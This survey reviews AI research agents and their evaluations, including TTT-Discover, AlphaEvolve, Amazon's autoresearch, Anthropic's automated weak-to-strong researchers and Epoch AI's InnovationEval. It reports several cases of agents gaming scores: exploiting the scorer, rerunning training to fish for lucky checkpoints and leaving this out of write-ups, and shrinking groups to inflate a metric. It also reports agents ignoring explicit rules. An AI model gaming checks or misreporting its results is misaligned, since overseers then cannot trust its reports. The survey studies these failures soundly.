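A search with frozen weights could do every step here except step 4. It can use earlier attempts to improve the next prompt, but not to change the model.

To choose starting points, the system ranks each stored solution s by

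Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, or the score of s itself if the system has not built on s yet. P(s) is larger for solutions with higher scores, n(s) counts how often the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. The second term makes the system more likely to choose solutions it has rarely built on.

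Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one outstanding solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt a with score R(a) the weight

w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point)

If β is 4 and one attempt scores 2 while the others score 1, the best attempt gets about 55 times the weight of each other attempt. Weights proportional to the scores would give it only twice the weight. The system adjusts β during the run because too large a value early on makes training unstable.

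### What the weight updates add

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of TTT-Discover separately on a programming contest. The aim was to speed up an operation from the protein-structure system AlphaFold on a graphics processor. Every version of the system used the same model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and made the same number of attempts:

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
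| Independent attempts, frozen weights | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, every attempt from scratch | 5,274 |
| Search from earlier solutions, frozen weights | 2,061 |
| The same search, with updates that raise the average score | 1,986 |
| The same search, with updates that favour the best attempts | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |

Weight updates barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Search alone cut the time by more than 60%, and adding weight updates that favour the best attempts cut it by a further 42%. The comparison isolates the effect of updating the weights, but it covers only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not tune the alternatives separately. The runs that updated the weights also used more compute for the same number of attempts.

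On other problems, they compared the full system with frozen-weight methods that also made 25,600 attempts with the same model. The first three rows below are bounds in mathematics, and the last is a score for removing noise from measurements of gene activity:

| Problem | Independent attempts | Evolutionary search | TTT-Discover | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
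| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Gene activity (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TTT-Discover beat both frozen-weight methods every time, but these comparisons are less informative about the effect of the weight updates. The independent attempts could not build on one another, and the evolutionary search used such long prompts that many of its answers were cut off. Even so, independent attempts beat the previous record on the Erdős problem, and evolutionary search nearly matched TTT-Discover on gene activity.

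Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, had earlier built a system that can run with its weight updates switched on or off. At each step, the model revises 32 stored programs 16 times each. The system scores the results, penalizes invalid programs and copies of existing ones, and updates the weights with GRPO. Wang and colleagues tested two small models and gave the frozen versions more steps than the trained ones. The scores are averages over three runs:

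| Problem | 8 billion parameters: trained, 65 steps | 8 billion: frozen, 100 steps | 1.5 billion parameters: trained | 1.5 billion: frozen, three times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.63595 | 2.350 | 2.099 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.521 | 1.549 | 1.641 | 1.677 |
| Hadamard matrix determinant (higher is better) | 0.570 | 0.552 | 0.481 | 0.492 |
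| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.944 | 0.942 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training improved the average in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on the matrix problem, where the frozen version did slightly better than the trained one but took three times as many steps. After equal numbers of steps, the trained version led by 0.481 to 0.326.

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on circle packing, froze it and gave it other problems. Its average results were better than the original model's, so it had learned something about revising programs that was useful beyond circle packing. A model rewarded only for correctly formatted changes did no better than the frozen model. When every training attempt began from the initial program, the model did worse than a frozen one that built on earlier programs.

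### Why the either-or question breaks down

A context management technique can start in the scaffold and later become part of training. A harness that starts fresh sessions may elicit an ability in an older model that the model's successor has without help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that Cursor, a coding software company, trains its Composer model to write its own summaries during reinforcement learning. KLong learned by imitation to continue a run from only its opening and a recent part. Whether long work needs training or a scaffold can therefore differ between generations of models, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needs both.

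A TTT-Discover run, which costs around $500, is training in the ordinary sense because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. It is also inference, because a user starts it to solve one problem and keeps the solution instead of the model. Yang and colleagues similarly trained a separate copy of their model for each Kaggle contest.

### Learning on the job

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that models with frozen weights cannot learn during a task. They compare making a discovery to doing a programming assignment that requires more than the textbook teaches. A student fails, learns from the failures and eventually understands a new idea. The researchers liken a model with frozen weights to a student "who can never internalize the new ideas", even if the model's prompt includes its earlier attempts.

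Yuksekgonul and colleagues' argument for training a model while it works on a problem is strongest when the problem is unlike anything in the existing training data. The model can concentrate on that problem instead of having to prepare before release for every problem it might meet, and its own attempts provide training data that did not exist before. The researchers also point to Go and protein folding, where learning often overtook search.

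Written memory can arguably provide much of the same benefit. A progress file that records why an approach failed can change what an agent does next, and the folder of notes improved Sonnet 4.5's search results without changing its weights. People can also read and correct notes, and a different model can use them.

But notes help only if the model records useful information. Anthropic had its models keep notes while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and its 31 note files read like a transcript of the game's dialogue. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organized files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. The newer model was probably better at the game in other ways too, but good notes evidently depend on abilities that training can improve.

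It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, which is to store the full record of events outside the context window so the agent can look up what a summary left out.

The AlphaFold experiment is some evidence against the reply. The frozen model could build on its best earlier programs, yet it did much worse than the version that also updated its weights. However, the frozen model received only those programs, without written lessons about why other programs had been slow. Neither study compared weight updates with a frozen model that kept such lessons.

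For most research, the choice between reinforcement learning at inference time and written notes may depend on how many attempts an agent can make. TTT-Discover learned from 25,600 scored attempts, while the GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym made about eight attempts at a project's main sub-task in each run. Eight results are far too few for this kind of reinforcement learning, but an agent can write down a useful lesson after a single failed experiment. TTT-Discover also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, and it leaves problems with only rare successes or no automatic check to future work.

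## Research systems in use

Since 2024, several research systems have worked for hours, days or weeks on problems their users wanted solved. The systems' makers describe which decisions the model and the scaffold each made and when people stepped in, so readers can ask how much of the long work to attribute to each.

### Fixed workflows around general models

Sakana AI released the first AI Scientist in August 2024. It called models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a fixed order to propose an idea, search the literature, change code, run experiments, write a paper and review it. A person had to supply working code for each research area as a starting point. Each paper cost about $15 to produce.

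The second version, from 2025, did not need the starting code and used a tree search to explore experiments, in runs that typically took several hours. With the organizers' consent, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported a negative result, scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. People had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

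In its 2026 Nature paper on the work, the team also reported that an automatic reviewer scored the system's papers higher when the system ran on newer models. The newer models presumably differed in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so this is evidence that better models help in general, but it doesn't show that training on long tasks in particular helps.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) gives the model even less control over the work. People write a program that scores solutions and mark which code may change. An evolutionary search then picks earlier programs and prompts Gemini 2.0 Flash or Pro to improve them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

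The AlphaEvolve team removed parts of the system one at a time. Results got worse without the evolutionary search and when a small model did all the writing. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had needed millions of model outputs and gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands and did better with stronger models. The model's quality therefore still mattered even with a good search program.

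Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a broad question from a person and works on them for up to 12 hours. About 200 agent runs analyse the data and read papers, and a shared, structured store of findings keeps them working towards the same goal. No single context window could hold all this work, so Kosmos needs the store to work for this long. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, including about 86% of those based on data analysis but only 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. Longer runs wouldn't obviously improve the interpretations.

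### Autoresearch and its use at Amazon

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is much simpler. A model edits a training script, runs it for five minutes on one graphics processor, keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. Karpathy reported that it tried roughly 700 changes in about two days when left alone. About 20 helped, and together these cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

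Wasting a five-minute experiment does little harm. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's book recommendation team used the same method on much slower experiments. The campaign lasted twelve weeks and included more than 220 experiments on two separate systems.

One system learns an embedding for each book, a list of numbers that places related books close together. The score is the share of cases in which the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. Engineers had spent four working weeks on the version the agents had to beat.

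The team added agents to the scaffold as problems appeared. The Researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the training script. The Code Fixer, on Claude Opus 4.6, repairs the script before it runs. The Criticizer, also on Opus 4.6, runs only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It then suggests a different direction in a few sentences.

| Set-up | Best score | Compared with the engineers' version |
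|---|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Researcher, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Researcher, free to rewrite the code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs the first time the team used it. One would have run a job meant for eight processors on a single processor for more than ten hours. The Criticizer made its most useful suggestion after five experiments with little progress, when it wrote that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The Researcher then described each book by the books people bought with it, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

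The gains from the scaffold are large, but the table is not a controlled comparison. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that each set-up built on the findings of earlier ones. The added agents also used a stronger model, Opus, while the Researcher ran on Sonnet. Some of the gain may come from having Opus read the code, whatever its role in the scaffold. The 6.90% is from the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score.

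The other system sorts books into a hierarchy of groups, and its experiments took less than an hour each. A single agent nearly doubled the main score, from 0.348 to 0.691, without people redirecting it. The best result, 0.735, came after a person decided to combine data on customers' behaviour with data on the books' content.

This agent also raised the score by making the groups ever smaller, until the lowest levels held single books and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The team had to limit the number of groups and add other measures. None of the 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria for a usable hierarchy, and the agent never questioned whether the criteria were compatible. A person concluded from the failures that they were not, and solved the problem outside the model.

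Written memory only partly worked. The agent had instructions not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again, because it caused overfitting. It tested this at least six times anyway, reasoning each time that the circumstances had changed. The information was in its prompt, so a better record would not have helped much. It looks like training would have to change this habit, or the scaffold would have to enforce the rule in code.

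The Researcher agent also noticed a problem that its instructions didn't mention. Only about 17% of the books had any purchase data, and the engineers' version left out the rest. While testing an unrelated change, the agent saw this gap and added a way to place the missing books using their descriptions. It could not have seen the gap without the statistics about the data in its instructions.

### Ten weeks with one agent

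Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an unnamed general-purpose model work on a single research problem for about ten weeks. The task was to design an image classifier that compares channels, the separate feature maps inside a network, whereas standard vision transformers compare regions of the image. The agent tried about 100 ideas and used about 2,400 hours of processor time.

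The scaffold was a simple loop. The agent read its research log, proposed one change, recorded its reasons, submitted the job and ended its turn. When the job finished, a small program started the agent's next turn. If accuracy improved, the agent added the change to the current best design. Otherwise, it reversed the change.

On CIFAR-10, a small set of images, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change, which added a standard component called a feedforward layer, supplied about four-fifths of the gain. Progress then slowed sharply:

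| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

After experiment 42, the researchers let the agent search the literature and encouraged it to change the code. The share of its proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The agent kept 38% of its changes, up from 21% during the plateau, though the average gain stayed small at 0.19 points. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the underlying agent was the same throughout, so it could evidently have proposed such changes earlier. But the agent got access to papers, permission to edit code and new instructions all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

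Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that in this run the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability. Their best argument is that a rule of keeping only improvements forces any agent to search greedily. The agent could not develop two designs at once or accept a temporarily worse result to reach a better one.

Some of the caution came from the model, however. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation on the same design. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, it kept only 2 of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

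The paper lists nine human interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. People decided when to move to a harder dataset, told the agent that it had stopped making progress, and gave it a list of directions, all of which it later tried in some form. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for failures during active periods. One run with one workflow and one model can't show the relative importance of workflow and ability. But the run suggests that the agent's main difficulty over ten weeks was deciding when to change direction, since it could already carry out individual experiments.

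### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. In this problem, a weak model labels training examples imperfectly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

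The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Wen and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel, each on its own copy of the problem. The agents had tools for training models, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code and a remote service that scored their predictions. Wen and colleagues prescribed no workflow because, in early trials, doing so often made the agents less flexible and lowered their results.

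Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in a further five days. According to Anthropic, that took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. The conditions also differed, since the agents could invent new methods, had far more working time and could ask for a score as often as they liked.

Starting each agent from a different research direction still made a clear difference, as the group improved faster and ended with a higher PGR. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. The model and tools were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from how people organized the work, although this took only a sentence or two of instruction and no elaborate scaffold.

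The best method also worked on mathematics and programming datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, it improved performance by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out a strong enough signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models used to develop them.

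The agents also exploited the scoring. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher. Limiting submissions stopped this kind of behaviour only when the limit was very tight, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

In a second study, from August 2026, Anthropic had automated researchers try to reduce ten known failures of small models, such as deception, without making the models less capable. It compared their methods with those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. The best automated methods did better than the human ones. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

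These methods transferred better than those in the earlier study. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. This doesn't contradict the weak-to-strong study, where assigned directions helped, perhaps because they made the agents try different things rather than because the suggestions were good.

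Both studies show that a current model can choose and carry out its own experiments for days when it has a good score to work towards. Neither tested an older model in the same set-up, or the same model with less training as an agent, so they don't show which part of Claude's development made this possible.

### How OpenAI measures its agents' success

The systems described so far worked on a few chosen problems, while OpenAI's figures cover the everyday tasks that its research staff give to coding agents. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization.

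OpenAI measured success with an AI agent that grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The November report counted success without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

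| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had changed its method since September, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, which could raise or lower the rates.

Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, and researchers delegate four routine tasks for every unusual one. The overall success rate is 52%. If the agents improve to 70% and 34%, and researchers respond by delegating equal numbers of each, the overall rate is still 52%, although the agents are better at both kinds of task. If researchers instead start by delegating an even mix to the original agents and learn to keep most of the unusual tasks for themselves, the rate can rise from 40% to 52% with no change in the agents.

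Agents' success depends as much on the type of work as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. The average success rate therefore rises if staff delegate more monitoring.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may also bias the rates. An analysis that nobody checked has no clear outcome, unlike a failed test or merged code, so the remaining tasks are probably those with better verifiers, on which agents tend to do well.

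Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show whether training or elicitation caused it. Researchers were using newer models by October. Median use also reached $2,400 per researcher per day that month, 62% more than in September, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI named changes in the agents' harnesses as one possible reason for the higher spending. Better models, better harnesses and more compute per task could each have raised the success rate.

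### The gap between benchmark and workplace horizons

METR's logistic formula allows a rough comparison with benchmark horizons. Using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two time bands, the October rates imply a 50% workplace horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon is roughly a 40-hour work week, about 18 times as long. The workplace horizon doubled about every five months, while METR's doubled about every 3.6 months.

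Naam's critique focuses on the 80% horizon, where the gap is wider. According to Naam, extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal estimate grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and concludes that benchmark-based forecasts overstate both what agents can do and how fast they are improving.

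The rough calculation above also shows slow growth, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. But success rates in both time bands roughly doubled or better over those months. The 80% horizon barely moved because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve, as can happen with METR's. Both estimates also extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour minimum in the data. The 50% figures are more trustworthy, and they still show a large gap.

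Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for the company's own researchers, a task it rates at three hours could take one of METR's contractors a day or more.

Some requests at work are also impossible to fulfil, for example because the idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to a necessary file. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. The objection matters most for the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach an overall rate of 80%, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. METR mostly avoids the problem by using tasks it expects a skilled person can finish.

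Counting only unassisted successes is also a strict standard. METR's tasks come with complete written instructions, but a researcher might give an agent a one-line request and add details later. Adding those details would count as an intervention even if the agent had made no mistake.

Benchmark horizons can depend on how runs are scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR produced three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored one kind of disputed run. The estimate was above 270 hours when those runs counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

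These replies could explain much of an 18-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier work. A method that lengthens a benchmark horizon tenfold, whether through training or at inference time, may therefore help much less with the work that researchers actually delegate. Agents doing that work often have to find out what the person wants and whether the result is good enough. This may be the ability they lack, since neither longer runs nor more reliable individual steps provide it.

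### Simpler scaffolds and better models

The systems differ most in how much freedom they give the model:

| System | Main models | What determined the next step | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | A fixed series of stages | Research area and starting code |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | An evolutionary search program | Scoring program and starting code |
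| Amazon's book embeddings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The Researcher, redirected when progress stopped | Data, score and limits |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | One unnamed model | The agent, within a keep-or-discard rule | Brief, changes of phase and new directions |
| Weak-to-strong researchers | Claude Opus 4.6 | The agents themselves | Problem, score and starting directions |

In 2024, a model needed a program to lead it from one stage of a small project to the next. By 2026, nine copies of a newer model could organize five days of work with little more than tools and a forum, and a prescribed workflow often hindered them. Sakana's latest system, the Agentic Scientist, also leaves most steps to its coding agents. We would expect these changes if models could now do much of what scaffolds used to do for them, as Brown of OpenAI predicted. This favours the view that the ability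 to do long autonomous research comes mainly from the models' development.

This is weaker evidence that training on long tasks was responsible. Opus 4.6 differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in many ways besides training as an agent, and the reports on these systems don't give the length of its training tasks. The problems differ as well. The first AI Scientist had to produce a whole paper, while the weak-to-strong researchers had one number to improve and could check it at any time. A simple scaffold may be enough for the second kind of work even with a somewhat weaker model.

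All of these systems also needed a scaffold. Even the freest agents relied on outside software to run their code, store their findings and score their results. Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model often changed the results. AlphaEvolve did worse without its evolutionary search, and the weak-to-strong researchers did worse without separate directions. eWeek reports that Leni, a commercial enterprise agent, scored 11 percentage points higher than its underlying model on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 15 points higher on GAIA.

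A direct test would run an older and a newer model in both the free weak-to-strong set-up and a fixed workflow like that of the first AI Scientist, with the same problem and budget each time. If the older model failed in the free set-up but came close to the newer one in the fixed workflow, the workflow would be making up for something that later training supplied. If the older model did badly in both, the workflow could not replace the better model. Sakana's comparison of models within one system covers half of this design. None of these reports covers the other half, which would give an older model the same freedom as Opus 4.6.

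## Research without quick feedback

Most of the systems described so far worked towards a score, such as a running time, a mathematical bound or a medal. Some researchers think this explains why training and search have worked so well, and why neither has yet produced an agent that can do open-ended research. Such research requires choosing the problem, deciding what would count as an answer and interpreting ambiguous results.

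The lack of a quick score is a problem for both training, which needs results to reinforce, and inference-time search, which needs results to build on. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that developers have trained existing agents heavily on well-specified problems, and that harnesses such as autoresearch and AlphaEvolve don't suit a task with no definite reward.

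*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Normal Technology, acknowledges that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and predicts quick gains on narrow goals such as making AI systems more efficient. It argues that such gains are unlikely to automate AI research as a whole, because researchers also have to test promising hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches, often without a clear sign that they are succeeding. The essay leaves open how quickly more targeted training or better scaffolds could overcome these limits.

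Its writers also argue that the parts of research AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, compared with about nine times as fast if AI does 90% of the work at that speed. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI can take on new kinds of work. Newsroom America reports a METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. By the same arithmetic, that could happen while agents were still no help with nearly half of the work.

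### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a discovery that people have made but the model has never seen. The first hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each, with no internet access, and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and continue until it succeeded or gave up.

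The task has a numerical score, but getting each score requires training a model, and scores vary by chance from run to run. InnovationEval therefore tests how agents cope with slow, noisy feedback, which is easier to handle than no feedback.

Sol's method improved on the baseline, while Fable 5's did not. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

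Both models reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a change has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out.

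Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. In their write-ups, the agents also described the new mechanisms in detail, even though these mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A person would therefore have to check everything the agents reported, which reduces the benefit of using them.

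Keeping the best score would not catch this problem, because it selects lucky runs along with good methods. A scaffold could guard against it by retesting the winning method several times and reporting the average.

### Models that knew the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 and gave it the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result.

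Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as it was in ResearchGym even after the agent received the central idea. If finding the idea had been the only obstacle, a model that already knew the idea should have closed the gap. Finding ideas may still be hard, since Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's higher score to memorization, which suggests that knowing the idea helped.

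Carrying out an idea takes judgement as well as programming skill. When a first attempt at SDPO does worse than the baseline, a researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the implementation is wrong. Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorized the paper, so it had good reason to expect the method to work, but it gave up anyway. Writing code faster would not have prevented this.

These results concern a single hidden method, and other discoveries might be easier or harder to match. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with more hidden methods.

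### Shadow evaluations

Agents in InnovationEval knew which number to raise, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a question. The researchers behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, wrote down their papers' main research questions. An agent then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to investigate each question and write a paper. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

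The team calls this a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the answers were not in the models' training data or on the internet, and that the reviewers knew the subject unusually well. Conference reviewers, by contrast, are often overworked and may know little about a paper's topic.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The reviewers rejected both papers outright. The team spent over a hundred hours studying the logs to find out why.

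The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Automatic reviews of their drafts raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continued in unpromising directions.

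They also stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could monitor their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use the money. They ignored explicit rules about how long the paper should be, how long to explore and how often to request reviews.

A reader of the Normal Technology essay commented that several of these failures, such as poor budgeting and stopping too soon, could come from the scaffold, OpenClaw, as much as from the model. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated the test with a second model and a second scaffold and found the same failures, so a fault specific to OpenClaw is unlikely to explain them. But both scaffolds may have lacked the same safeguards. The second test also changed the model and the scaffold together, so it can't separate their effects.

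The essay acknowledges other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the agent's. The team made many choices in designing the study and interpreting its results. The writers are also known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, so they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became fixed on early conclusions and couldn't use feedback.

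Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the two rejections because they show the same kinds of bad decisions in both projects.

### METR's judgement tasks

In one of the judgement tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. A good design has to address a question that matters and produce a result that helps to answer it, so the task is close to choosing a research problem. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

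METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model succeeded on some that no public model METR had tested could do. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

In November, METR (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

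### Strong engineering, little novelty

A quick, trustworthy score does not by itself lead agents to new methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026), a study led by the Chinese company Meituan, tested seven leading models on 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task started from a working but deliberately poor solution, such as a slow program, and an automatic verifier scored the agent's improvements from 0 to 1. Every model attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

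The researchers used the verifier's results to score three parts of the agent's work. Solution framing measures how early the agent finds a high-scoring direction and how high it scores. Execution measures how reliably its changes run and give correct results. Feedback control measures how well it keeps its best result and recovers when a change makes things worse.

| Model | Average final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
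|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

The three scales measure different things, so a framing score of 0.6 isn't directly comparable to an execution score of 0.9. The differences between models are more informative. All seven scored at least 0.88 on execution, while their framing scores ranged from 0.473 to 0.612. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished close together, but GPT-5.5 was better at making changes work and Gemini was better at responding to setbacks.

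The agents' main weakness also depended on the type of task. In low-level GPU programming, they had trouble finding good optimizations but rarely lost the ones they found. In model development, their changes almost always ran, but the agents were much worse at keeping their progress.

Li and colleagues then had judging models assess the novelty of 252 solutions, the best of the three for each model and task. Only three counted as new methods. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques, so the team described current agents as "engineering optimizers" rather than fully autonomous researchers.

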